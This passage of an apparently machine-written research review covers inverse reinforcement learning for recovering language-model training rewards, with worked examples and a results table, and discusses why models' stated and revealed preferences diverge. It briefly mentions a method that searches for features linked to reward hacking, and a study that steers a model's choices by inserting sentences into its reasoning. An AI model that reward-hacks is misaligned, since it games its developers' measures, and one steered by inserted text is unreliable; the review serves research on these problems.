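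Under ideal conditions, these pairs can nevertheless recover the reward that MaxEnt IRL looks for. The training in this study penalised departures from the original model. If $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty, the best trained model gives each reply $o$ a probability

$$\pi(o)\propto\pi_0(o)\,e^{R(o)/\lambda}.$$

This is the maximum-entropy form, with the original model's probabilities in place of equal starting weights. Suppose the original model gives a polite reply 20% of the time and a rude one 80% of the time, and training changes this to 60% and 40%. If we draw one reply from each model, 48% of pairs have a polite reply from the trained model and a rude one from the original, and 8% have the reverse. The fitted difference is $\log(48/8)$, or 1.79, which equals the reward difference divided by $\lambda$. Fitting MaxEnt IRL to the trained model's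 replies alone, with equal starting weights, would give $\log(60/40)$, or 0.41, because it would count the original model's tendency to give rude replies as part of the reward.

Patel and colleagues' main proposal, failure-aware IRL, gives extra weight to pairs that the current reward misranks or barely separates. It can find these "failures" from the scores alone or with toxicity labels. The table shows results for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The first column gives the probability that a randomly chosen preferred output scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, and the second gives the STARC distance from the true reward, where lower is better.

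| Method | Correct order | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Maximum-entropy" fit | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, using labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware, without labels | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The version without labels was the best classifier and the furthest from the true reward. According to the paper's text, its distance was the smallest, but the table shows it was the largest. Giving extra weight to failures might itself cause the problem. In the example above, the 8% of pairs in the "wrong" order are needed to estimate the reward difference. Doubling their weight would reduce the estimate from 1.79 to $\log(48/16)$, or 1.10.

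Patel and colleagues prove that stricter requirements on failures shrink the set of possible rewards. A smaller set is less ambiguous, but it may exclude the true reward. The reconstructed rewards were still useful. Retraining with failure-aware rewards reduced toxicity to about 6%, compared with 9% for the standard method and 4% for the true reward.

*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) addresses the ambiguity more directly by estimating a distribution over rewards, which shows where the data leave the reward uncertain. It can then flag unfamiliar prompts on which the inferred reward is unreliable. *IR³* (2026) fits a separate reward network and searches it for features linked to reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what its developers intended.

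Even a perfect reconstruction would recover only the training reward, which may not match what any person wants. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that when many people supply the comparisons, the fitted score depends on how the researchers sampled and combined their answers.

### Why stated utilities and behaviour disagree

One explanation for the gap is that answers depend on the wording and layout of the question. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) includes a term for the order of the options when fitting a language model's choices, because order is known to affect them. If a model picks the first option 60% of the time when the options are equally good, the order adds 0.41 to the log-odds of picking that option. The analyst can remove this effect by showing each pair in both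 orders, but this does not remove the effects of wording or setting.

Differences in setting can make stated and revealed preferences diverge even when both are measured as rankings. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a protocol that first asks models which of two abstract values is more important, then presents 3,000 dilemmas and credits the values that support each chosen action. Several values may support the same action, so one can gain credit for a choice that another drove. Correlated fuel and time savings caused the same difficulty in Roadworld. Some of the disagreement between stated and revealed preferences could therefore come from the scoring.

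Weak planning is a second possible explanation for the gap. Choosing between two described outcomes takes no planning, but Zhou and Ackerman's incentive works only if the model connects better writing with winning, and winning with the outcome. Planning probably matters in the longer games studied by Abels and colleagues, who included it in their fitted model. But the gap remained in the final rounds of those games, and reasoning did not make Zhou and Ackerman's incentives effective, so weak planning seems unlikely to be the main cause.

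The third possibility is that the models have no stable preferences. Okcu and colleagues showed how easily text can change a model's choice. They interrupted the model's reasoning and added a sentence saying that its second-favourite move was correct. In cases where the model finally made a different move, the sentence always made the suggested move the favourite if the final move had a probability below 0.7 at the point of interruption. Even if that probability was at least 0.95, the sentence did so 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the favourite in only 9.6% of cases.

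However, entirely unstable preferences would not produce utilities that predict 94% of new choices, or fits that transfer between games. The results are easier to explain if models have preferences that are fairly consistent within one kind of situation but change between situations. A model may answer generously when asked about sharing money, but try to win when playing a game with payoffs. Abels and colleagues used only one description of each game and one wording of each profile, so their results can't show how much the preferences depend on phrasing. They suggest varying the number of competing objectives separately from how the prompt presents the outcomes, which would help distinguish a real change in priorities from a response to the format.
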